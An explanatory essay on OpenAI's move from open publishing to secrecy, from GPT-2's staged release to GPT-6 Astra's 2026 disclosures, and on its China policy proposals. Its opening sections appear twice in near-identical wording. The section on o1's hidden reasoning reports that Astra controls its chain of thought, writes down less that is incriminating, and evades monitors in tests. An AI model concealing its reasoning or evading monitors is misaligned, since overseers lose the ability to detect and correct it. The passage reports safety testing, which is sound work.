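# OpenAI's move from open publishing to secrecy, and its policy proposals on China

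## What did OpenAI promise about openness, and how did its practice change up to 2020?

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the chatbot ChatGPT and the GPT language models behind it. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and others founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory that meant to publish its work. In 2019 it held back its largest language model for nine months, citing the risk of misuse. In 2020 it described a much larger one in detail but let outsiders use it only through OpenAI's own computers. By 2023 it no longer disclosed how it had built its leading model, GPT-4. In 2025 it began urging the US government to act against Chinese AI developers, and it again released a language model, gpt-oss, for anyone to download.

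### Weights, open models and APIs

A language model is a program that continues text. Its weights, or parameters, are numbers, often billions of them, that store what it has learned. Training adjusts them until the model predicts its training text well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, which means training it further on other text. Once others have copies of the weights, the developer cannot take them back.

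Anyone may download an open-weight model's weights and use or alter the model, but its training data and code may stay private, so outsiders may not be able to rebuild it. A strictly open-source model comes with the code and the information about its training data needed to study and rebuild it, but people often use the term loosely for open-weight models. The main alternative to both is an API (application programming interface), through which users send text to the developer's computers and get the model's output back, usually for a fee. The developer keeps the weights and can monitor how people use the model and cut off their access.

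Publishing a paper about a model is a separate act again, and a laboratory can do it while keeping the weights.

### The founding announcement and the Charter

OpenAI (2015) announced itself on December 11, 2015 as a nonprofit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", that wanted AI to be as broadly and evenly distributed as possible. Its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code, and any patents would be "shared with the world". OpenAI also promised to collaborate freely with other institutions, and expected to work with companies to research and deploy new technologies.

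These promises are narrower than people sometimes remember. The promise about patents is unconditional, but the one about research is only to encourage publication, which leaves the decision with the researcher or the laboratory. The founders did not use the term "open source", and they made no commitment on weights or training data. Still, they attached no conditions to publishing and did not warn that they might publish less later, so a reader in 2015 could reasonably have expected open publication to be the norm.

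That warning came in April 2018 in the OpenAI Charter, which sets out the principles that guide the company's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that it was then publishing most of its AI research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

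The two documents made different promises about openness. In the Charter, OpenAI forecast that it would publish less, and gave safety and security as the reason. Any comparison of its later conduct with the Charter has to allow for that forecast, but also for the reason given. OpenAI did say in the Charter that it would need "to marshal substantial resources", but it did not list revenue or competition among the grounds for publishing less.

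### The 2016 emails and Musk's lawsuit

The founders had discussed such a retreat in private much earlier. Sutskever, then research director, wrote to Musk, then co-chair, that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". InformationWeek's *OpenAI Claps Back at Musk Lawsuit, Releases Private Emails* dates the email to January 2, 2016, 22 days after the announcement. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk agreed, replying "Yup."

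Responding to an essay on whether AI should be open, Sutskever worried that publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous, with enough hardware, to build an unsafe system. But in the fuller text that VentureBeat printed, he also called sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". This remark is a parenthesis in one email, so we would not read too much into it.

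## What did OpenAI promise about openness, and how did its practice change up to 2020?

OpenAI is the San Francisco artificial intelligence company that develops the chatbot ChatGPT and the GPT series of language models behind it. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and others founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory that intended to publish its work. In 2019 OpenAI held back its largest language model for nine months, citing the risk of misuse. In 2020 it described a much larger model in detail but let outsiders use it only through OpenAI's own computers. By 2023 it no longer disclosed how it had built its leading model, GPT-4. In 2025 it began urging the US government to act against Chinese AI developers, and it again released language models for anyone to download, under the name gpt-oss.

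### Weights, open models and APIs

A language model is a program that continues text. It stores what it has learned in its weights, also called parameters. These are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and train it further on other text, which researchers call fine-tuning. The developer cannot take the weights back once others have them.

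An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, though its training data and code may stay private. Outsiders can use and alter the model but may not be able to rebuild it. An open-source model, in the strict sense, also comes with the code and data information needed to study and rebuild it, but people often use the term loosely for open weights. The main alternative to both is an API (application programming interface), which lets users send text to the developer's computers and get the model's output back, usually for a fee. The developer keeps the weights, can watch how people use the model, and can cut off their access.

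Publishing a paper about a model is a separate act again, and a laboratory can do it while keeping the weights.

### The founding announcement and the Charter

On December 11, 2015, OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a nonprofit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", that wanted AI to be as broadly and evenly distributed as possible. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and that any patents "will be shared with the world". It also promised to collaborate freely with other institutions, and expected to work with companies to research and deploy new technologies.

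These promises are narrower than people sometimes remember. The promise about patents is unqualified, but the one about research is only to encourage publication, not to require it. The founders did not use the phrase "open source", and they made no commitment on weights or training data. Still, they attached no conditions to publishing and gave no warning that OpenAI might later publish less. A reader in 2015 could reasonably have expected it to publish openly as a rule.

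The OpenAI Charter, published in April 2018, sets out the principles by which the company pursues its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI here means highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that it was then publishing most of its AI research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

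OpenAI made different promises about openness in the two documents. In the Charter, it said it expected to publish less for safety and security reasons, so any comparison of its later conduct with the Charter has to allow for that. OpenAI also wrote there that it anticipated needing substantial resources, but it did not list revenue or competition among the reasons for publishing less.

### The 2016 emails and Musk's lawsuit

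The founders had discussed such a retreat in private much earlier. Twenty-two days after the announcement, on January 2, 2016, Sutskever, then research director, wrote to Musk, then co-chair, that "it will make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI, according to InformationWeek's *OpenAI Claps Back at Musk Lawsuit, Releases Private Emails*. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk agreed, replying "Yup."

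Sutskever argued for closing on safety grounds. Responding to an essay on whether AI should be open, he worried that publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous, with enough hardware, to build an unsafe system. But in the fuller text of his email that VentureBeat printed, he called sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". This parenthesis in one email is weak evidence of what the founders as a group intended, but it shows that at least one of them saw openness as useful for a while rather than as a principle. Brockman suggested something similar in public that same month, when he called the mission OpenAI's one immutable goal and everything else a tactic.

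The emails stayed private for eight years. Musk, who had left OpenAI in February 2018, sued the company and Altman on February 29, 2024. He alleged that OpenAI's close relationship with Microsoft had undermined an original mission of creating open-source technology (Metz, 2024). In the complaint, he called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (quoted in Fortune, 2024). On March 5, OpenAI (2024) published the exchange with Sutskever and argued that Musk had understood that the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". The main text of that post ends its quotation from the exchange just before the words about recruitment.

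Musk's "Yup" is good evidence against Musk, but weaker evidence against everyone else who took the 2015 announcement at face value, since they could not see the email.

The courts have not settled whether OpenAI owed anyone open research or open models. Musk sued in federal court in August 2024, and the case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026 on claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. His lawyers argued that Altman and Brockman had used the $38 million he donated to build a for-profit venture that abandoned its original mission. On May 18, 2026, the jury took less than two hours to find the claims too late under the statute of limitations, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, so the verdict contains no finding on openness.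 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their advisory verdict and dismissed the claims "as untimely" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, insisted that the decision was substantive, not technical. Musk called it a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

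### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI first acted on the Charter's forecast in a prominent way in February 2019, ten months after publishing the Charter. It had trained GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs of text, in four sizes. It published a paper and the smallest version but withheld the other three, because it feared that people would use them to generate fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abusive posts on social media. It then released the remaining sizes one at a time, which it called staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), written mostly by OpenAI employees, is the main account.

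| Month in 2019 | Model released | Released alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Paper and blog post |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs of all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report on social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, a stronger detector |

OpenAI reasoned that larger models tend to produce better output, so experience with a small model could inform the decision on releasing the next one. It also expected the delay to give researchers time to work on countermeasures and the public time to grow more skeptical of what it reads. OpenAI released only part of the training data, so even in November GPT-2 was open-weight but not strictly open-source.

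In the meantime, OpenAI gave outside groups early access to GPT-2. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether people believed the model's writing. They fed it the opening of a real New York Times article, generated 20 continuations with each of three model sizes, and kept the three or four most readable. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66 percent of the time, and those from the two larger versions around 75 percent of the time, which was statistically similar to the rate for real Times articles.

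Choosing outputs by hand makes a model look better than it is, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study with an automated pipeline and a score that combined clarity, accuracy and believability. Many participants noticed errors and explained them away. This time, going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made less difference than going from 355 million to 774 million, and the difference showed mostly in the best outputs rather than the average ones. Most of the measured gain in persuasiveness was therefore already public by August, when OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model.

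A second partner, a center on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, fine-tuned GPT-2 on four sets of extremist writing. The resulting models produced text consistent with each ideology. Fine-tuning also made the text much harder for GROVER to detect. GROVER is a model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington that can write and detect fake news.

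OpenAI's detection results were mixed. Its simple detector correctly classified 88 percent of samples for the smallest model and 74 percent for the largest, in a test where guessing would score 50 percent. When the researchers limited the model to its 40 most likely choices for each next word, accuracy rose to between 93 and 97 percent. A stronger detector, built on the language model RoBERTa, reached about 95 percent on text from the largest GPT-2. But accuracy depended heavily on how the text generator was set up, and some detectors fell to the level of guessing when that setup changed.

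If one post in a hundred is machine-written, even a detector that is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds of post will flag about five human posts for every machine-written one it catches. Solaiman and colleagues declined to draw strong conclusions about automated detection, and expected platforms to rely more on metadata, such as how fast an account posts.

OpenAI found very little actual misuse of GPT-2. Its staff monitored public forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organizing hate movements. They saw some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, a few explicit plans, and no sign that anyone was writing the code to carry them out. The people discussing misuse showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that monitoring public forums can reveal little of what a government or a skilled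 criminal group does in private. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

### Objections to the staged release

Solaiman later wrote in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that the episode "sparked debate". During that debate, Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher then at Caltech and Nvidia, publicly accused OpenAI of hyping the model, spreading fear and thwarting reproducibility.

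The charge of seeking publicity concerns motive, and nothing OpenAI published can settle it. But OpenAI's own monitoring lends some support to a more practical complaint, that announcing GPT-2 brought it to the notice of some of the people OpenAI was worried about, even if they proved unable to do much with it. Solaiman and colleagues believed that the forum talk about misusing the model was due to the media attention after its announcement.

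OpenAI addressed reproducibility through partnerships. Four institutions, including Cornell and Middlebury, studied the model before its full release. Under the standard agreement, a partner had to submit any manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher and could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. OpenAI conceded that negotiating case by case scaled badly, and that private sharing should not excessively harm researchers with limited computing resources. A Stanford-led survey, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), later proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, partly so that outside auditors would not fear losing access after an unflattering finding.

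Other researchers thought withholding models was the wrong defense. Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who built the text generator GROVER, found that its largest version could recognize its own writing with 92 percent accuracy, and they argued that releasing generators helps people defend against them. OpenAI agreed that release had benefits but replied that it also enables misuse and that "defenses are not impenetrable".

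Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had reproduced the largest version of GPT-2, but decided against publishing it after talking with other researchers. In August, three months before OpenAI's full release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two students at Brown University, published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions, it could no longer rely on "security through obscurity", because motivated actors could replicate the rest. They added that before the GPT-2 announcement they had not known how quickly others would build similar systems.

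So the staged release delayed full publication by months at most. The delay was useful, since the credibility and detection studies date from that period. But the fears about low-skilled users look overstated in hindsight. The 774-million-parameter model was public from August and was nearly as persuasive as the largest, yet by November OpenAI had still seen no significant move toward misuse.

### GPT-3 and the API

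OpenAI handled its next model, GPT-3, differently. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model in May, is an open publication by most standards. It covers eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and gives each one's number of layers, layer width, batch size (how much text the model processes per training step) and learning rate (how far each step moves the weights). The largest has 96 layers. Each model was trained on 300 billion tokens, or word fragments. A specialist could learn from the paper how OpenAI had built GPT-3. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) compares GPT-3's 570 gigabytes of training text with 40 for GPT-2.

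But OpenAI released none of the weights. Instead, in June 2020 it opened an API, at first to selected users. It gave three reasons in the announcement. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large that few organizations other than big companies could run them, so an API would spread the benefits more widely. And OpenAI could respond to misuse, because it could narrow or withdraw access to an API but not to weights that people had already downloaded.

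The point about size is sound for the largest model, which takes up 350 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, far more than any single graphics processor of the time could hold. But size does not explain why OpenAI also withheld the small versions, the smallest of which was about as big as the version of GPT-2 it had released on the first day in 2019.

The point about misuse is also sound, but it seems inconsistent with what OpenAI had written seven months earlier. In November 2019 Solaiman and colleagues foresaw that someone would build a public API for producing synthetic text at scale, and called it "a substantial threat" because easy tools let unskilled people do harm. OpenAI would presumably answer that it screened its users and could cut off their access, while an unscrupulous operator would not.

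OpenAI did not give money as a reason for withholding GPT-2. By its own account, though, its leaders had realized in early 2017 that AGI would take vast computing power and billions of dollars a year. The nonprofit has raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. In March 2019, according to OpenAI's timeline of its dispute with Musk, it announced OpenAI LP, a company within the nonprofit that could take investors' money but capped their returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, and OpenAI said it would license some of its technology to cover its costs, with Microsoft as its preferred commercial partner.

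The order of events is evidence against the simple explanation that investors made OpenAI less open. OpenAI first withheld GPT-2 a month before announcing the capped-profit company, and it released the largest version four months after Microsoft's investment. In 2020, however, OpenAI had a product to sell, and releasing the weights for free would have let any cloud provider sell the same model. Commercial and safety reasons now both favored withholding the weights, so the decision on GPT-3 alone cannot show which mattered more. In September 2020, Microsoft obtained an exclusive license to GPT-3 that gave it access to the underlying model, while other customers continued to use GPT-3 through the API.

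## Why did OpenAI stop saying how its models are built?

In 2020 OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights but published a paper explaining to specialists how it had built the model. When it released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, it withheld that explanation too. By then, ChatGPT had become an unexpected hit after its launch in November 2022, and OpenAI had struck a $10 billion partnership with Microsoft in January 2023, as Guzman noted in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (2023).

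### The GPT-4 technical report

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes in one paragraph how OpenAI made the model. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard neural network design for language models. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token of a document, using publicly available and licensed data. It then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training pushes it toward the kind they prefer. OpenAI gave no further details about the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), dataset construction, training method "or similar". It cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as its reasons.

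| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.5 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters | No figure |
| Training data | 40 gigabytes of web pages linked from Reddit | Sources and their shares of the mix | "Publicly available" and licensed data, no sources |
| Training compute | No figure | About 3.14 × 10²³ operations | No figure |
| Training method | Outline, without the length of training | Main settings for all eight models | Names of the two stages |
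| Weights | Public by November 2019 | Private | Private |

OpenAI's papers became less informative abruptly, with GPT-4. Earlier, the GPT-3 paper had given more detail than the GPT-2 paper.

OpenAI did publish a good deal about what GPT-4 could do. On a simulated bar exam, the model scored 298 out of 400, around the 90th percentile of human test takers, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored around the 10th. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, GPT-4 got 86.4 percent right, compared with 70.0 percent for GPT-3.5. OpenAI reported weak results too, such as a 2 out of 5 on both Advanced Placement English exams. It also published a system card describing the model's risks and the testing it had done with outside experts, and released its software for evaluating models as open source.

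The most technical part of the report concerns prediction. OpenAI could not afford to tune a run as large as GPT-4's by trial and error, so it wanted to know in advance how the model would turn out. It trained much smaller models by the same methods and fitted a curve to their final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is the training compute, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the small models. Since b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c is the loss that remains however much compute is used. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of its own code by fitting the formula to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

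OpenAI also used models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a programming test. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended. The predictions were close except in the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

Other developers would have liked to use this method, but they could learn little from the description. The charts show that the prediction worked, but they give compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can't tell how much GPT-4 took. OpenAI also gave no values for the constants a, b and c.

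OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 had seen a minority of the exam problems during training. It said it had rescored the model without them and reported the lower of the two scores. Nobody outside the company could repeat that check either, because OpenAI had not released the training data.

### What Sutskever said, and what critics objected to

Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the omissions in two interviews that week. He told Fortune the main reason was that "it is simply a competitive environment", and that OpenAI did not want rivals to copy its achievement quickly (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*). He said safety would become a reason to limit information later, as models grew more capable.

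Sutskever ranked the reasons in the same order for The Verge, calling safety "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". In *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, Vincent also asked him why OpenAI had changed its approach. "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong," Sutskever said. He argued that if AI was going to become extremely powerful, it made no sense to open-source it, and that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years.

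This account of a change of mind fits poorly with his 2016 email to Musk, still private in 2023, about becoming less open. He also shifted the subject somewhat by talking about open-sourcing GPT-4, which would have meant releasing the model itself, when many of the critics were asking for facts about it.

Ben Schmidt, a vice president at Nomic AI, complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about GPT-4's training set. He told Vincent that people need to know what a model was trained on to judge where it will fail, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car with no experience of snow. William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, accepted that a company has every right to keep such details private, but asked how outside researchers were supposed to suggest fixes when the model went wrong.

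Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good. But she objected to companies making such decisions alone, and wanted independent third parties to have a larger role in them.

Sutskever conceded there was "merit" in the idea that wider study of models helps people develop safeguards, and OpenAI gave some academic and research institutions access to its systems for that purpose. In the technical report, OpenAI said it planned to share further details with outsiders who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency.

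### Which omissions does each reason explain?

Competition explains every item on OpenAI's list. A rival that knows a model's size, compute and data mix can skip many expensive trial runs.

Safety explains less of the secrecy. A published training method could help a reckless or hostile group build a dangerous model, but only if the group had the chips and money to use it. In 2023 those groups were mostly large companies and governments, so keeping the details from dangerous developers would have looked much the same as keeping them from competitors. Such a group would have learned little from the parameter count alone. Safety is also at least partly a reason to disclose information about the training data, which Schmidt wanted in order to find out where the model was unsafe to use.

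Some observers suspected a legal motive that OpenAI did not mention. Artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing companies that had trained image generators on web content. When Vincent raised this, Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the parameter count. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data. His failure to reply is weak evidence of a legal motive. Fear of copyright suits would explain why OpenAI withheld details of the data, but not why it also withheld the parameter count.

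Neither interview mentions China, and neither does the sentence in the report where OpenAI gave its reasons. Sutskever spoke of "many many companies who want to do the same thing", which could include Chinese ones, but the threat he described was commercial. If OpenAI already saw secrecy as protection against a rival state, it had an obvious opportunity to say so and did not.

### The hidden reasoning of o1

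In September 2024 OpenAI began to withhold part of what its models write. Its new model o1 worked through a problem in a long "chain of thought" before answering, but users saw only a summary of this text. OpenAI still charged API customers for the hidden part. In the announcement, OpenAI said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought.

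According to the argument from monitoring, a developer may be able to catch a model planning to manipulate a user if the model reasons freely in text. This works only if the developer does not train the reasoning to look acceptable, because such training could teach the model to conceal its intentions. But without that training, the reasoning may contain things a company would not want customers to see, so the company hides it.

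This is a fair argument for hiding raw reasoning from the public, but not from outside safety researchers. The competitive reason is that other developers could train their own models on the raw text. This practice is called distillation, and OpenAI later accused Chinese developers of it.

Monitoring has since become less dependable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. Astra sometimes evaded the company's monitors when OpenAI's testers told it to. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the system card for the next version, released in November. He relays OpenAI's findings that the new Astra is even better at evasion in some tests and that the company had strengthened its protections against unauthorized distillation.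 OpenAI could reply that exposing the reasoning would make it even less reliable, but the competitive reason for hiding it has held up better than the safety reason.

### OpenAI in the Transparency Index

Since 2023 a group of researchers, mostly at Stanford, Princeton and MIT, has scored AI developers on how much they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 100 indicators, each worth one point. They cover the resources that went into a model, the model itself, and its use after release. Examples include the compute used in the final training run, the five largest sources of licensed data, and whether users can see intermediate tokens, such as the chain of thought. The score counts disclosures, so a company that fully documents a dangerous model can still score well.

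OpenAI scored 48 in 2023, 49 in 2024 and 35 in 2025, against averages of 37, 58 and about 41. Among the six companies scored in all three years, OpenAI fell from second place to fifth, ahead only of Meta.

Some of the 14-point drop comes from changes to the test, because Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several stricter. The fall in rank is better evidence, since every company was scored on the same new indicators. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that OpenAI submitted its own report on its reasoning model o3, so the scorers are also unlikely to have missed something.

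Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave OpenAI no points for basic information about its model, including size and architecture. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI also received none. Withholding these details had disappointed researchers in March 2023, but it was common practice by 2025. IBM, which sells mainly to businesses, scored 95, so a commercial developer can disclose nearly everything. But IBM was not competing to build the most capable model, and probably had less to lose. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba scored 32 and 26 even though they publish their models' weights, which reveal little about how a company made a model.

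### What OpenAI disclosed in 2026

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. About one of its more than 70 pages covers data and training. OpenAI wrote that it had trained Astra on "diverse datasets", filtered the data, and used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason. It did not disclose the model's size, its architecture or the compute used. It also dropped a sentence on the kinds of sources its data came from. That sentence, which appeared in *Update to GPT-5 System Card* in December 2025 and again for GPT-5.6, listed the public internet, partner companies, users, and human trainers and researchers.

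OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form required by the European Union's AI Act, is more informative. It states that the company used more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and states that OpenAI used conversations from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to users' settings, and synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

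The form allows vague answers. Its highest option is "more than 10 trillion," so the true figure could be far larger, and OpenAI described the websites it had crawled only by type. Still, this is more than OpenAI volunteered about GPT-4's data. The first version of the same form for GPT-5.2, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), is dated July 30, 2026, more than seven months after that model's release. Regulation seems to have made OpenAI disclose facts it would otherwise have kept secret.

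OpenAI now publishes far more about safety than it did in 2019 or 2020, including results that reflect badly on its models, such as Astra's ability to evade monitoring. This matches the forecast in its 2018 Charter that sharing safety research would become more important. OpenAI also rated Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By OpenAI's own measure, Sutskever's prediction that models could easily be used to cause harm has come true, and the safety case for secrecy is much stronger than it was in 2023. But OpenAI was already withholding the same kinds of detail when he ranked safety behind competition as a reason for doing so, so today's dangers cannot be why the practice started.

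OpenAI is more willing to discuss what its models achieve than how it builds them. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company said that Astra had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. It attributed the model to "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which is about as specific as the system card.

Mathematicians can check a published proof and build on it without knowing anything about the model that helped find it, and the proof reveals almost nothing about that model. The amount of computing power used and the number of failed attempts don't affect whether the theorem is true, but anyone trying to judge how capable the model is, or to build a similar one, would need to know both.

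## What has OpenAI asked the US government to do about Chinese AI?

OpenAI did not mention China when it explained in 2023 why it was withholding GPT-4's details, but by March 2025 it was citing China in support of nearly everything it wanted from the US government. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. On March 13, OpenAI sent 15 pages of proposals to the White House, which was collecting them for its AI Action Plan. In the covering letter, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs wrote that DeepSeek's progress showed that America's lead was narrow and shrinking (Lehane, 2025).

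### The five proposals of March 2025

OpenAI asked the federal government to shield companies from state laws on the security of the most advanced models if they volunteered to work with federal agencies on testing. Those companies would also receive classified intelligence about threats. Lehane counted 781 AI bills proposed in the states that year, and argued that the bills would help China because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He is probably right about enforcement, but the same argument applies to almost any domestic regulation of AI.

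OpenAI wanted to keep the framework of a Biden-era export rule that sorted countries into three tiers, but move many more countries into the top tier and drop the rule's caps on how much computing power each country could buy.

| Tier | Countries, as OpenAI would define them | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| I | US allies and others that commit to "democratic AI principles" | Open to American AI, with security requirements for data centers |
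| II | Countries with a history of letting US chips or technology reach Tier III | Stricter security, with a path to Tier I |
| III | China and a few countries aligned with it | No access to American AI systems, strict chip controls |

This was a sales strategy as well as a security policy. Lehane described the potential market as the whole world except China and its few allies. In Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*, he compared the opportunity to the one in 1944, when the US set out to build the world's financial system on the dollar.

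OpenAI also asked the government to preserve its ability to train on copyrighted material under fair use, the American doctrine that permits some uses of protected works without the owner's consent. Lehane argued that Chinese developers would use the same works regardless of the law, so if American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* called it absurd to suggest that America would immediately lose to China if its companies had to pay for data. The newsletter's writer disclosed that he co-hosts a podcast at The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI, and that his boyfriend works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic. OpenAI already had content deals with News Corp and Vox Media, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Argues US Will Forfeit AI Lead to China*, so it could evidently pay for some of its data and still compete.

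OpenAI also wanted tax credits, government purchase guarantees and faster permits for data centers and power lines, and warned that investors' money would otherwise go to projects "backed and shaped by the CCP". Security approval for AI tools sold to federal agencies took 12 to 18 months. OpenAI wanted it to be faster, and noted that China had ambitious targets for using AI in its administration and military. One criterion it suggested for faster approval was having a model in the top 20 on a recognized test, which OpenAI could easily meet.

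Platformer observed that OpenAI and Meta were both using DeepSeek's rise to justify policies they had sought before anyone had heard of the company. OpenAI's summary of its submission (2025) partly supports this, describing the proposals as derived from an Economic Blueprint it published in January or, for copyright, as an update to it. DeepSeek's success was therefore probably not the original reason for most of the proposals, though they may still have been good ideas.

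### Did OpenAI ask for a ban on DeepSeek?

Two accounts of OpenAI's submission go further than its text supports. TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* reported that OpenAI wanted DeepSeek banned in government, the military and intelligence services. The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy researchers at Georgia Tech, read the submission as a call to ban Chinese-made models in every Tier I country.

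The ban is one item in a list of security requirements that the US could set for data centers in Tier I countries. It would bar them from using "PRC-produced equipment", such as Huawei's Ascend chips, "and models that violate user privacy and create security risks", including theft of intellectual property. The wording could mean all Chinese models or only those that violate privacy. But the ban applies to data centers that depend on American technology, and Lehane did not propose to stop people from using DeepSeek's app or downloading its models. The reference to military and intelligence services probably comes from the previous item in the list, which would bar relationships with those services in Tier III countries.

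He went further on hardware and recommended that the US coordinate "global bans" on Chinese-aligned AI infrastructure. He also warned of "significant risk" in building on DeepSeek's models in critical infrastructure. The press reading was inaccurate but had some basis, because a government that accepted his description of DeepSeek would have had good reason to restrict it widely.

OpenAI did not ask for American research to be closed, either. Lehane called the question of open or closed models "a false choice", wrote that the country needed both, and wanted open models to be readily available to developers in friendly countries. He added that any controls on weights should balance protecting American technology against getting other countries to adopt it. This position did not commit OpenAI to doing anything itself, and at the time it had not released a language model's weights since GPT-2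 in 2019.

### Is DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled"?

Lehane described DeepSeek as "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available", and wrote that its users give up their privacy and security. Only "freely available" is beyond dispute. He gave no figures or documents to show that the state subsidizes or controls DeepSeek. The only outside source he linked in the passage is a Cisco security test, which doesn't address subsidies or state control.

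DeepSeek belongs to a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, and TechRadar knew of no direct evidence that the government controls it. The Internet Governance Project rejected outright the claims that the government subsidizes and controls DeepSeek, though it too offered no evidence about the company's finances. *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from FDD, a Washington think tank critical of Beijing, describes DeepSeek as integral to the Chinese military's efforts to streamline its health care. Such use is weak evidence that the state controls the company, since anyone can use a downloadable model.

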